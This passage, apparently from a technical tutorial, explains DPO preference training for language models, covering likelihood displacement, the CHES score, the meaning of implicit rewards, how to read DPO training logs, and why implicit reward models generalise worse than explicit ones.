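At that stage, the network has turned the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its unembedding $u_z$. The token's logit is the inner product $\langle u_z, h \rangle$. Razin and colleagues treat the hidden embeddings and the unembeddings as the trainable parameters and ignore the layers that produce $h$. For a pair of single tokens, one DPO step then changes the logits in two ways:

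- It adds $c\,h$ to the chosen token's unembedding and subtracts $c\,h$ from the rejected token's. The chosen logit rises by $c\|h\|^2$, the rejected logit falls by the same amount, and the other logits stay the same.
- It adds $c(u_w - u_l)$ to the hidden embedding. This changes the logit of every token $z$ by $c\langle u_z, u_w - u_l \rangle$, including tokens that appear in neither response.

The softmax converts these changes into a change in the chosen token's log-probability:

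$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx c\Big[(1 - p_w + p_l)\,\|h\|^2 + \langle u_w - \bar u,\; u_w - u_l \rangle\Big]$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of all the unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The first term is never negative. The second can be, if likely tokens have unembeddings that line up with $u_w - u_l$ better than the chosen token's own unembedding does. This happens more easily when $u_w$ and $u_l$ are similar, because subtracting $u_l$ then removes much of what would have helped the chosen token.

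A model with three tokens and two-dimensional embeddings can show the effect. Suppose the unembeddings are (4, 2) for "No", (2, 4) for "Never" and (6, −4) for "Yes", and the hidden embedding is (1.5, 0.6). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction (2, −2).

| Token | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.58 | +6.6c | −3.0c |
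| Never (rejected) | 0.10 | −6.6c | −16.2c |
| Yes | 0.32 | +20.0c | +10.4c |

The step widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as intended. But the direction that separates them aligns much more closely with "Yes" than with "No", so the probability of "Yes" rises and the probability of both other responses falls.

In general, apart from the two tokens in the pair, the tokens that gain most in log-probability are those with the largest inner product $\langle u_z, u_w - u_l \rangle$. These need not be similar in meaning to the chosen token. Unembeddings often encode meaning as directions, but $u_w - u_l$ can point largely away from $u_w$. Razin and colleagues split this difference into a part along $u_w$ and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part was longer for every model and token pair they measured. Intuitively, "No" and "Never" share the idea of negation, and subtracting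 one unembedding from the other removes it. The remaining difference may align with "Yes" as well as it does with "No".

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt quoted a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After supervised fine-tuning on one-token answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with one chosen and one rejected token. They did this for ten random prompts per token pair and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose.

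| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in chosen probability | Gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

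When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen answer, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. Tokens with a different meaning gained probability only when the two tokens were similar.

Earlier papers attributed likelihood displacement to large datasets, long responses, limited model capacity or the initial fine-tuning. These runs show that none of these is necessary for it to occur. The probability of the chosen response also fell in models trained without the initial fine-tuning, and under IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of an ever larger one.

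Each number in the table, though, is the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs, and the token had often risen first. In the Gemma-2B runs with "No" preferred over "Never", the probability of "No" ended 0.84 higher than before DPO. "Sure" gained 0.86 over the full Llama-3-8B runs. Both tokens fell at some point during training, but neither case meets Razin and colleagues' definition of likelihood displacement, which requires the chosen token to end below its starting probability.

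The rise of "Yes" was also brief. In OLMo-1B, its probability had risen by 0.40 on average by step 5, and it was among the three tokens that gained most in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept. By step 25 it had dropped out of the top three, and spellings of "no" with a leading space had taken most of the probability. In Gemma-2B, "yes" was among the top three at step 5 in two runs out of ten, and "Yeah" in one. The theory describes the direction of change at a single moment, so it is compatible with a reversal lasting only a few steps. A run that stopped during such a reversal could still leave the model giving the opposite answer.

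### Can a single chosen token fall?

Yuan and colleagues prove that in a single-token pair the chosen token's probability rises and the rejected token's falls, which seems to contradict these experiments. They assume that training changes only the unembeddings and that the model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens. The inner product of the two gradients is then $-\|h\|^2/M$, and a gradient step raises the chosen token's log-probability by $c\|h\|^2$ and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount.

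Razin and colleagues prove that with a fixed hidden embedding the chosen token cannot become less likely, whatever the probabilities are, because the second term in their formula disappears and the first is never negative. In the three-token example, the change to the unembeddings alone would raise the log-probability of "No" by $1.3c$. The change to the hidden embedding lowers it by $4.4c$, for a total change of $-3.0c$.

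The two results therefore agree. Real training changes the hidden embeddings, so the probability of a single chosen token can rise or fall, depending on the unembeddings and the current probabilities. In GPT-2, the probability of "Positive" rose when "Negative" was the rejected response, while in OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell for a time when "Never" was the rejected response. Ren and Sutherland's proof of the squeezing effect also uses fixed features, so Razin and colleagues conclude that squeezing cannot fully explain likelihood displacement.

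For longer responses, holding the hidden embeddings fixed no longer prevents the chosen response from becoming less likely, because every position uses the same unembeddings. Yuan and colleagues consider two responses that differ only in their last token. The probability of the last chosen token still rises, but the probability of the whole response may not. Changing the unembedding of "blue" to make it more likely at the end of a sentence can also make it more likely at earlier positions, where it takes probability from the correct words. This can affect more positions when the shared beginning is longer.

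### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues extend their analysis to whole responses by comparing every position in the chosen response with every position in the rejected one. Each comparison contributes the inner product of the two hidden embeddings, multiplied by a coefficient

$$\alpha_{k,k'} = \big\langle \mathbf{1}_{y_k} - p_k,\; \mathbf{1}_{y'_{k'}} - p_{k'} \big\rangle$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{y_k} - p_k$ is the log-softmax gradient for the token at position $k$ of the chosen response, and the other vector is the same thing at position $k'$ of the rejected one. The coefficient lies between −2 and 2. It is positive when both responses have the same token at the two positions and each context favours the same alternatives, and it tends to be negative for different tokens after the same text. This fits the pattern in GPT-2, where shared words had similar gradients and "positive" and "negative"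 did not. The chosen response also has products between its own positions, which mostly help it to rise.

Across the three models and two datasets, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive on average. Razin and colleagues simplify by setting them all to 1 and leaving out the terms that depend on the unembeddings. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_k h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}, \quad H_l = \sum_k h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}$$

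Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the corresponding sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the log-probability of the chosen response. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the data and no gradients.

The CHES formula has the same form as the condition from the previous section, under which the chosen response becomes less likely if $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, but it uses summed hidden embeddings in place of the gradients. Because of the simplifications, the sign of the score does not exactly predict whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely, so the score is more useful for ranking pairs.

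CHES depends on more than how similar the two responses are. Identical responses score zero, since their gradients cancel and DPO has no effect on either. A high score requires the two sums to point in similar directions and the rejected sum to be longer. Swapping the labels of a pair also changes the score, and the two scores add up to $-\|H_w - H_l\|^2$, so they cannot both be positive. Edit distance stays the same when the labels are swapped, so it cannot distinguish a pair in which both likelihoods would fall from the swapped pair, in which both would rise.

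### Testing CHES on preference data

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and from AlpacaFarm, a dataset that includes human comparisons. From each ranking they took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the lowest score, the three quartiles and the highest score. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one pass, or 16 updates, and measured the average change in the log-probability of that subset's chosen responses. They repeated this with two other rankings, one based on length-adjusted edit distance and the other on the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings.

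On UltraFeedback, the order of the subsets by CHES score exactly matched their order by how much the likelihood of the chosen responses fell. That likelihood fell sharply in the subsets with the highest scores and rose in those with the lowest. Under the other two rankings, it rose in almost every subset, and the few falls were small. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

A small edit distance between responses can still make the chosen log-probability fall in a dataset of near-identical pairs, as in the GPT-2 test. But a high overlap between the gradients is not enough to cause a large fall. If the two responses are almost the same, most of the upward and downward pushes cancel, so the chosen log-probability can change only slightly in either direction.

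Response length probably explains part of the success of CHES. Razin and colleagues noticed that in high-scoring pairs the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, while in low-scoring pairs the chosen response was often longer. The reason is that hidden embeddings tend to point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive. In the extreme case where every hidden embedding is the same vector of length 1, the score depends only on the numbers of tokens, $n_w$ and $n_l$:

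$$\text{CHES} = n_w n_l - n_w^2 = n_w (n_l - n_w)$$

A chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 5,000, and swapping the lengths would give −7,500. A longer rejected response also has more tokens contributing to its gradient, so the gradient conditions are consistent with the score.

The comparison did not include the simplest alternative, ranking pairs by their difference in length. The experiment therefore shows that CHES beats edit distance, but not how much the hidden embeddings add to a token count. Razin and colleagues also define a version that replaces the two sums with averages over tokens, which removes the direct effect of length. This version was still useful when they used it to filter data for refusal training.

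### Interference between prompts

A pair can also interfere with the responses to a different prompt. For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues show that the effect of another pair on the chosen token $y_w$ is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, multiplied by

$$\alpha = \mathbb{1}[y_w = \tilde y_w] - \mathbb{1}[y_w = \tilde y_l] + \pi_\theta(\tilde y_l \mid x) - \pi_\theta(\tilde y_w \mid x)$$

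where $\tilde y_w$ and $\tilde y_l$ are the other pair's chosen and rejected tokens, and each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the set of prompts from the single-token experiments, all the inner products between prompts were positive for all three models, so a negative $\alpha$ meant a downward push.

The obvious case is a contradiction, where one prompt's chosen token is another's rejected token. Suppose the chosen token for the first prompt is "Yes", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "No" 0.08. A second pair that prefers "No" to "Yes" gives $\alpha = -1 + 0.90 - 0.08 = -0.18$.

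Pairs with no tokens in common can also interfere. If the second pair prefers "No" to "Never", $\alpha$ is $0.01 - 0.08 = -0.07$. Training on this pair also makes "No" more likely after the first prompt, and some of that probability comes from "Yes". One such pair has a small effect, but a dataset can contain thousands of them. This is one way that semantic spillover, as Kim and colleagues call it, could lower the chosen likelihood when a model trains on many pairs at once.

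### Evidence from a newer model

The CHES experiments used models from 2024. *GAW-PO* is a more recent but indirect test of the idea that overlap between the gradients of chosen and rejected tokens does damage. It weakens the downward push on the rejected tokens whose gradients overlap most with those of the chosen tokens. Its experiments start from the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 and use about 209,000 preference pairs.

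At $\beta = 0.1$, the average score over 11 benchmarks was 41.99, compared with 41.02 for ordinary DPO. The gain was uneven. The score on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 45.45 to 49.81, while the score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 33.26 to 29.76.

The difference was much larger with a smaller $\beta$. DPO did best at about 0.02 and had lost almost all its performance by 0.002, where *GAW-PO* reached its best average. The choice of tokens to protect mattered, because random weights and uniform weights with the same average did worse. A weaker penalty may also have helped, since the method pushes every rejected token down less than DPO does.

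The comparison included AAO, an earlier method that gives less weight to tokens with a close match in the other response. It finds these matches using input embeddings, which ignore the surrounding text. Its average was 40.52, slightly below DPO's. The two methods differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the CHES experiments, in which matching words was a poor substitute for comparing what the model computes in context. *GAW-PO* measured benchmark scores, not the likelihood of the chosen responses, so it did not test whether CHES predicts falls in that likelihood for a model of this generation.

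## What the trained scores mean

DPO trains implicit rewards, and training software plots them. They are easy to mistake for grades or probabilities. Comparing them with logits and reward model outputs helps show what they measure.

### What can shift in each score

A logit is meaningful only relative to the other logits in its context, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. In the earlier example, the four logits after "So long and thanks for" were 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Adding 5 to each multiplies every exponential, and therefore their sum, by about 148, so the four probabilities stay the same.

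Adding a constant to a reward model's outputs for all responses to one prompt similarly leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the same language model also remains optimal for reinforcement learning after this shift.

Log-probabilities have no such freedom, because adding a constant to all of them would change the total probability.

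| Score | What one can add without changing the predictions | What fixes the level |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Any constant, the same for all tokens in a context | Nothing, but the softmax removes the constant |
| Reward-model output | Any constant, the same for all responses to a prompt | Nothing in the loss |
| Log-probability | Nothing | The probabilities must sum to one |

The loss does not determine the absolute level of a model's rewards, so some developers set it by convention, shifting the rewards to average zero for each prompt. A response that scores zero is then average for its prompt, but may still be bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that such scores give no trustworthy threshold for accepting a response. It proposes a reward model that predicts a distribution over ratings, and uses extra labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie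 the ratings to quality. Adding these labels changed the average benchmark score by less than one point at each of four model sizes, so fixing the level had little effect on how well the models ranked responses.

### Deriving the implicit reward

DPO's reward comes from the problem that the older approach solves with reinforcement learning. Given a reward $r(x, y)$, that approach looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

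$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses the model writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

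To find the best model, multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divide by the total:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The total $Z(x)$ is the partition function. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \big[ \log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x) \big]$$

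If we substitute this expression into the objective, the reference model's terms cancel, leaving $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimal model.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. But it has the same value for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other:

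$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The right-hand side is DPO's margin. The loss needs only this difference, so training can proceed without $Z(x)$.

The implicit reward therefore equals the underlying reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The subtracted term is a kind of average of the rewards for the reference model's responses, with extra weight on high rewards. A response has a positive implicit reward if its underlying reward is above this average. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model has two equally likely responses to each of two prompts.

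| Prompt | Response | Underlying reward | $\beta \log Z$ | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Better | 2 | 1.62 | +0.38 |
| A | Worse | 1 | 1.62 | −0.62 |
| B | Better | 0 | −0.57 | +0.57 |
| B | Worse | −2 | −0.57 | −1.43 |

Differences in implicit reward are correct between responses to the same prompt, but implicit rewards can put responses to different prompts in the wrong order. The better response to B has a higher implicit reward than the better response to A, although its underlying reward is lower by 2. This is because the reference model did badly on prompt B, so training could improve on it more. In practice, comparing across prompts is even less meaningful, since the underlying rewards also come from comparisons within prompts and their levels are arbitrary.

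All this is exactly true only for a model that solves the reinforcement-learning problem. During DPO training, the implicit reward is an estimate, and the data constrains only the differences in that reward between compared responses.

### Three models with the same loss

For a single pair, many different sets of probabilities are consistent with these differences. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 0.02 each and all other responses together 0.96. With $\beta = 0.1$, the following three trained models have the same loss. The implicit rewards are in brackets, with the other responses treated as a single response.

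| Model | Chosen | Rejected | All others | Margin in implicit reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.02 (0) | 0.02 (0) | 0.96 (0) | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both rise | 0.5 (+0.32) | 0.05 (+0.09) | 0.45 (−0.08) | 0.23 | 0.585 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 0.1 (+0.16) | 0.01 (−0.07) | 0.89 (−0.01) | 0.23 | 0.585 |
| Both fall | 0.01 (−0.07) | 0.001 (−0.30) | 0.989 (+0.003) | 0.23 | 0.585 |

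All three models make the chosen response ten times as likely as the rejected one, which gives a margin of $0.1 \times \ln 10 = 0.23$. But out of 100 answers to this prompt, the first model would give the chosen response about 50 times and the third about once.

A constant for each prompt cannot account for this, because it would shift the implicit rewards of all responses equally, and here the pair shifts relative to the others. The implicit reward of the chosen response is 0.40 above that of the other responses in the first model, 0.17 above in the second, and 0.07 below in the third. Each model is optimal for some underlying reward, and these rewards differ in whether they rank the chosen response above everything else the model could write. The pair contains no information about that ranking, but comparisons between the chosen response and some of the other responses would provide some.

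Training a separate reward model on a pair also provides no information about responses outside that pair. But the reward model can raise both scores in the pair without lowering any others, while a language model that raises both probabilities must lower the total probability of all other responses, because its probabilities must sum to one.

### Scores for single tokens and unfinished responses

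A response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so its implicit reward is too, with each token contributing $\beta$ times its own log-ratio. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) examined these contributions in a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and introduced two errors, changing the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the job from entry level to management. The token scores identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. They present this as a qualitative observation that needs a larger study.

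A token's contribution is not simply the reward for that token. For an optimal model, they show that

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s, a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token, $s'$ is the text with that token added, and $V$ is the value still to come from a given point. A token can therefore score highly because it leads to a promising continuation. When we add up the contributions, each $V$ in the middle of the response appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. The value at the end is zero, and the value at the start depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses in a pair.

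Many different assignments of reward to tokens predict exactly the same preferences between whole responses. This matters when developers use implicit rewards to grade unfinished answers, such as the steps of a mathematical solution. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a mismatch between how one such method is trained and how it is used. The method trains the log-ratio of the whole response to predict whether the final answer is correct, then uses the log-ratio to score the beginnings of responses, even though it has no training labels for those partial scores.

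### Should the chosen reward fall?

The implicit reward of the chosen response often becomes negative during DPO training. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that this is to be expected. Their argument starts from the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

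A KL divergence is never negative, so this average is zero at the start of training and becomes negative as soon as the model's probabilities change. The reference model's probabilities fit its own samples better than any others could, so any change makes those samples less likely on average.

The result constrains the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference model, not the log-ratio of any particular response. In the three-model example, the average log-ratio is −0.64, −0.05 and −0.05, yet the chosen response becomes more likely in the first two models. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that the argument needs a further step to reach a conclusion about chosen responses. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If the reference model then generates responses with the same distribution as the chosen ones, the average over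 its samples is also the average over the chosen responses, so the chosen responses' average log-ratio must fall.

One experiment compared preference training with and without fine-tuning first, using Pythia 2.8B and the TL;DR summaries. With fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both responses declined while the margin between them grew. Without it, the average implicit reward had little clear trend, and the rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero. A related method showed the same contrast on a robotics task, where implicit rewards rose without fine-tuning.

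These results support the argument, but real fine-tuning meets its condition only approximately. After one or two passes over the chosen responses, a model can usually still fit them better, so their likelihood has room to rise. This may be why it rose before falling in Ren and Sutherland's runs. The argument also puts no limit on the fall, so it is consistent with an average drop of 1 in log-probability as well as the drop of 61 in Sasaki and Sato's GPT-2 run.

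When pairs are on-policy, with both responses sampled independently from the reference model, the chosen and rejected responses taken together are ordinary samples from that model. The mean of the average chosen log-ratio and the average rejected log-ratio is then minus the KL divergence. Because KL divergence is never negative, the two averages cannot both rise on new pairs of this kind, though the chosen average can rise if the rejected average falls by more. Yuan and colleagues' Mistral run, in which both rose, used summaries from other models without fine-tuning on them, so this limit did not apply.

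The average log-ratio on samples from the trained model is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is positive whenever the two models differ. This is true however badly training has gone, so a positive average implicit reward on a model's own responses is not evidence that those responses are good.

### Reading a training log

The documentation for TRL, a Hugging Face library that many preference-training scripts use, defines four reward metrics for DPO. Each logged value is an average over pairs.

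| Metric | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen reward | $\beta$ times the change in the chosen response's log-probability from the reference | Some chosen responses can fall while the average rises |
| Rejected reward | The same for the rejected response | Some rejected responses can rise while the average falls |
| Margin | Chosen reward minus rejected reward | Whether both responses rose, both fell or they separated |
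| Accuracy | Share of pairs in which the chosen reward is higher | How large the differences are |

The quickest check for likelihood displacement is the sign of the chosen reward. If the reward is negative, the chosen responses are on average less likely than before DPO. Dividing the reward by $\beta$ gives the average change in log-probability, so a chosen reward of −2 at $\beta = 0.1$ means the log-probability fell by 20 on average.

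A user on Hugging Face's forum asked how to interpret a chosen reward that had climbed to 15 and a rejected reward that had dropped to −35. If $\beta$ was 0.1, the chosen responses had gained 150 in log-probability on average and the rejected ones had lost 350. A pair with the resulting margin of 50 has a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ in the DPO gradient, so training on it has effectively stopped.

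Margin and accuracy are more informative together. If nine pairs have a margin of −0.1 and a tenth has a margin of 10, the average margin is 0.91, but the accuracy is only 10%. A model can also order every pair correctly by tiny amounts, which gives perfect accuracy with a small average margin. Only the separate chosen and rejected rewards show which way the two likelihoods moved. The code in Lambert calculates these rewards only for monitoring, after computing the loss from the difference.

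Logs may also include the log-probabilities themselves. These vary with response length, so a sudden dip might only mean that the batch contained longer responses. The implicit reward largely avoids this problem by subtracting the reference model's log-probability for the same text.

A logged score can also be either the sum or the average of the token log-probabilities, and the two can rank responses differently. Suppose one response has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −240, and another has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −100. The short response is far more likely as a whole, but the long one has the higher average per token, at −1.2 compared with −2.0. Only the sum is the log-probability of the whole response, but the average is more useful for judging how much the wording has changed. A fall of 20 in the sum lowers the typical token's probability by about 10% in a 200-token response,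 but by 63% in a 20-token one. Some preference losses train on the average, and for those it is the natural quantity to monitor.

### When the likelier response is still the rejected one

Even with an accuracy of 100% in the log, the rejected response can remain the likelier one, as in the earlier pair that training brought to log-probabilities of −70 and −60. Let $c$ be the rejected response's lead in log-probability under the reference model. Then

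$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{m}{\beta} - c$$

where $m$ is the margin in implicit reward. The chosen response becomes the likelier one only when $m$ exceeds $\beta c$. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, state this as a condition on the loss, which must fall to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the requirement quickly becomes severe.

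| Rejected response's lead under the reference, $c$ | Margin needed | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 |

Gaps this large are common when responses differ in length. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer and each extra token has a probability of 0.6, the extra tokens alone lower its log-probability by about 26 nats.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response is at least as likely as the rejected one. They tested four public models of about 7 billion parameters, two trained with DPO and two with reinforcement learning, on AlpacaFarm. Ranking accuracy was 40–42% with summed log-probabilities and 53–54% with log-probabilities averaged per token. The summed results are below chance, but chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability.

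They also calculated what perfect training could achieve. If a share $\alpha$ of annotators prefers the chosen response, the optimal model multiplies the reference model's ratio of chosen to rejected probability by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. With 75% agreement and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 59,049, enough to overcome a log-probability lead of about 11 for the rejected response. For summed log-probabilities, the median ideal accuracy over a range of $\beta$ was between 93% and 99%, depending on the model. The calculation assumes training on the same comparisons used in the test, with the true shares of annotators' votes. The public models may have trained on other data, so only part of the gap comes from the way DPO or reinforcement learning works.

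Their own training runs are more direct evidence. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked how the models ranked the responses in each training pair. In the Pythia run, which they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the validation loss reached its minimum. The loss fell mostly because DPO widened the margin on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

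Chen, Malladi and colleagues conclude that DPO is poorly suited to correcting rankings. Their calculation supports this, but the wrong rankings may not be a fault. The DPO loss rewards a change relative to the reference model, and a careful long answer can reasonably be less probable than a short, poor one. They also do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

One test compared ranking accuracy, which measures how well the model tells the given responses apart, with the quality of the model's own responses, using GPT-4 to judge 500 of them. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the win rate rose together. As the parameters moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

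### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

Developers can also use a DPO-trained model as a judge, scoring new responses by their implicit reward. The alternative is an explicit reward model, which is trained separately and has its own output layer. Both can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss, so one might expect them to judge equally well.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models, using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about even, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of the experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by up to 7%.

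The difference between explicit and implicit rewards carried over to further training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds in which Gemma-2B wrote new responses, a reward model labelled them, and DPO trained on the results. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit rewards and to 11.1% with implicit ones.

One proposed explanation is that the implicit model has the harder task of learning to write good responses, while an explicit model only has to recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit model, based on Pythia-1B, could not write a single valid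 route, but it ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%.

A model can reliably score correct responses above incorrect ones and still almost never write a correct one, because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of a response's probability to its probability under the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 1 in implicit reward requires the correct responses to become at most about 22,000 times as likely. If their combined probability was $10^{-30}$ under the reference model, that increase would raise it to only about $2 \times 10^{-26}$.

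Razin, Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the implicit model's dependence on exact wording. They calculated how one training step on a pair changes the score of a new response, assuming that the network's hidden embeddings stay fixed. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_w - h_l \rangle$$

where each $h$ is the hidden embedding of a prompt with its complete response. These embeddings tend to encode meaning, so a new response that means the same as the chosen one usually gains, even if it has no words in common with it. For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of token positions, weighted by the coefficients from the CHES derivation. Because these can be negative for different tokens that fit the same context, raising the chosen wording can lower a synonym.

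In the earlier example, training on "blue" and "green" with free logits changes the log-probabilities of "clear" and "grey" by the same amount, so their implicit rewards stay equal and the model learns nothing about which is better. Razin, Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for one-token responses and fixed embeddings, an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of tokens that were not in the training data stays at exactly 50%. An explicit model can do better if the embeddings separate good responses from bad ones.

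They then trained all the parameters, using statements that a model could agree or disagree with. The chosen responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement, with four wordings of each. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly. Such a low score means training had consistently pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. Kim and colleagues instead found that a close paraphrase of the chosen response became more likely after one step. The two results are compatible if Kim and colleagues' paraphrase shared more wording with the original, but the experiments also differ in length of training and in what was measured.

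A larger comparison used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and gave the following average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
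| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The rows with changed wording fit the explanation well. In the third row, the implicit model beat the explicit model by 10 points on mathematics and code after training on general chat, so it is not always worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues do not settle why. Their results also differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who found almost no gap on new pairs from the training dataset. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not close the gap, and neither did training explicit models on the embeddings of every token instead of only the last.

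Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is less controlled. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO averaged 55.4, while explicit reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The explicit models differ from the Tulu model in their training data and sometimes in their base model, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from how the reward is computed.

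## When a falling chosen likelihood does harm

When the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, the harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. For example, if the chosen response is "No", a shift to "no" keeps the same answer, while a shift to "Yes" reverses it.

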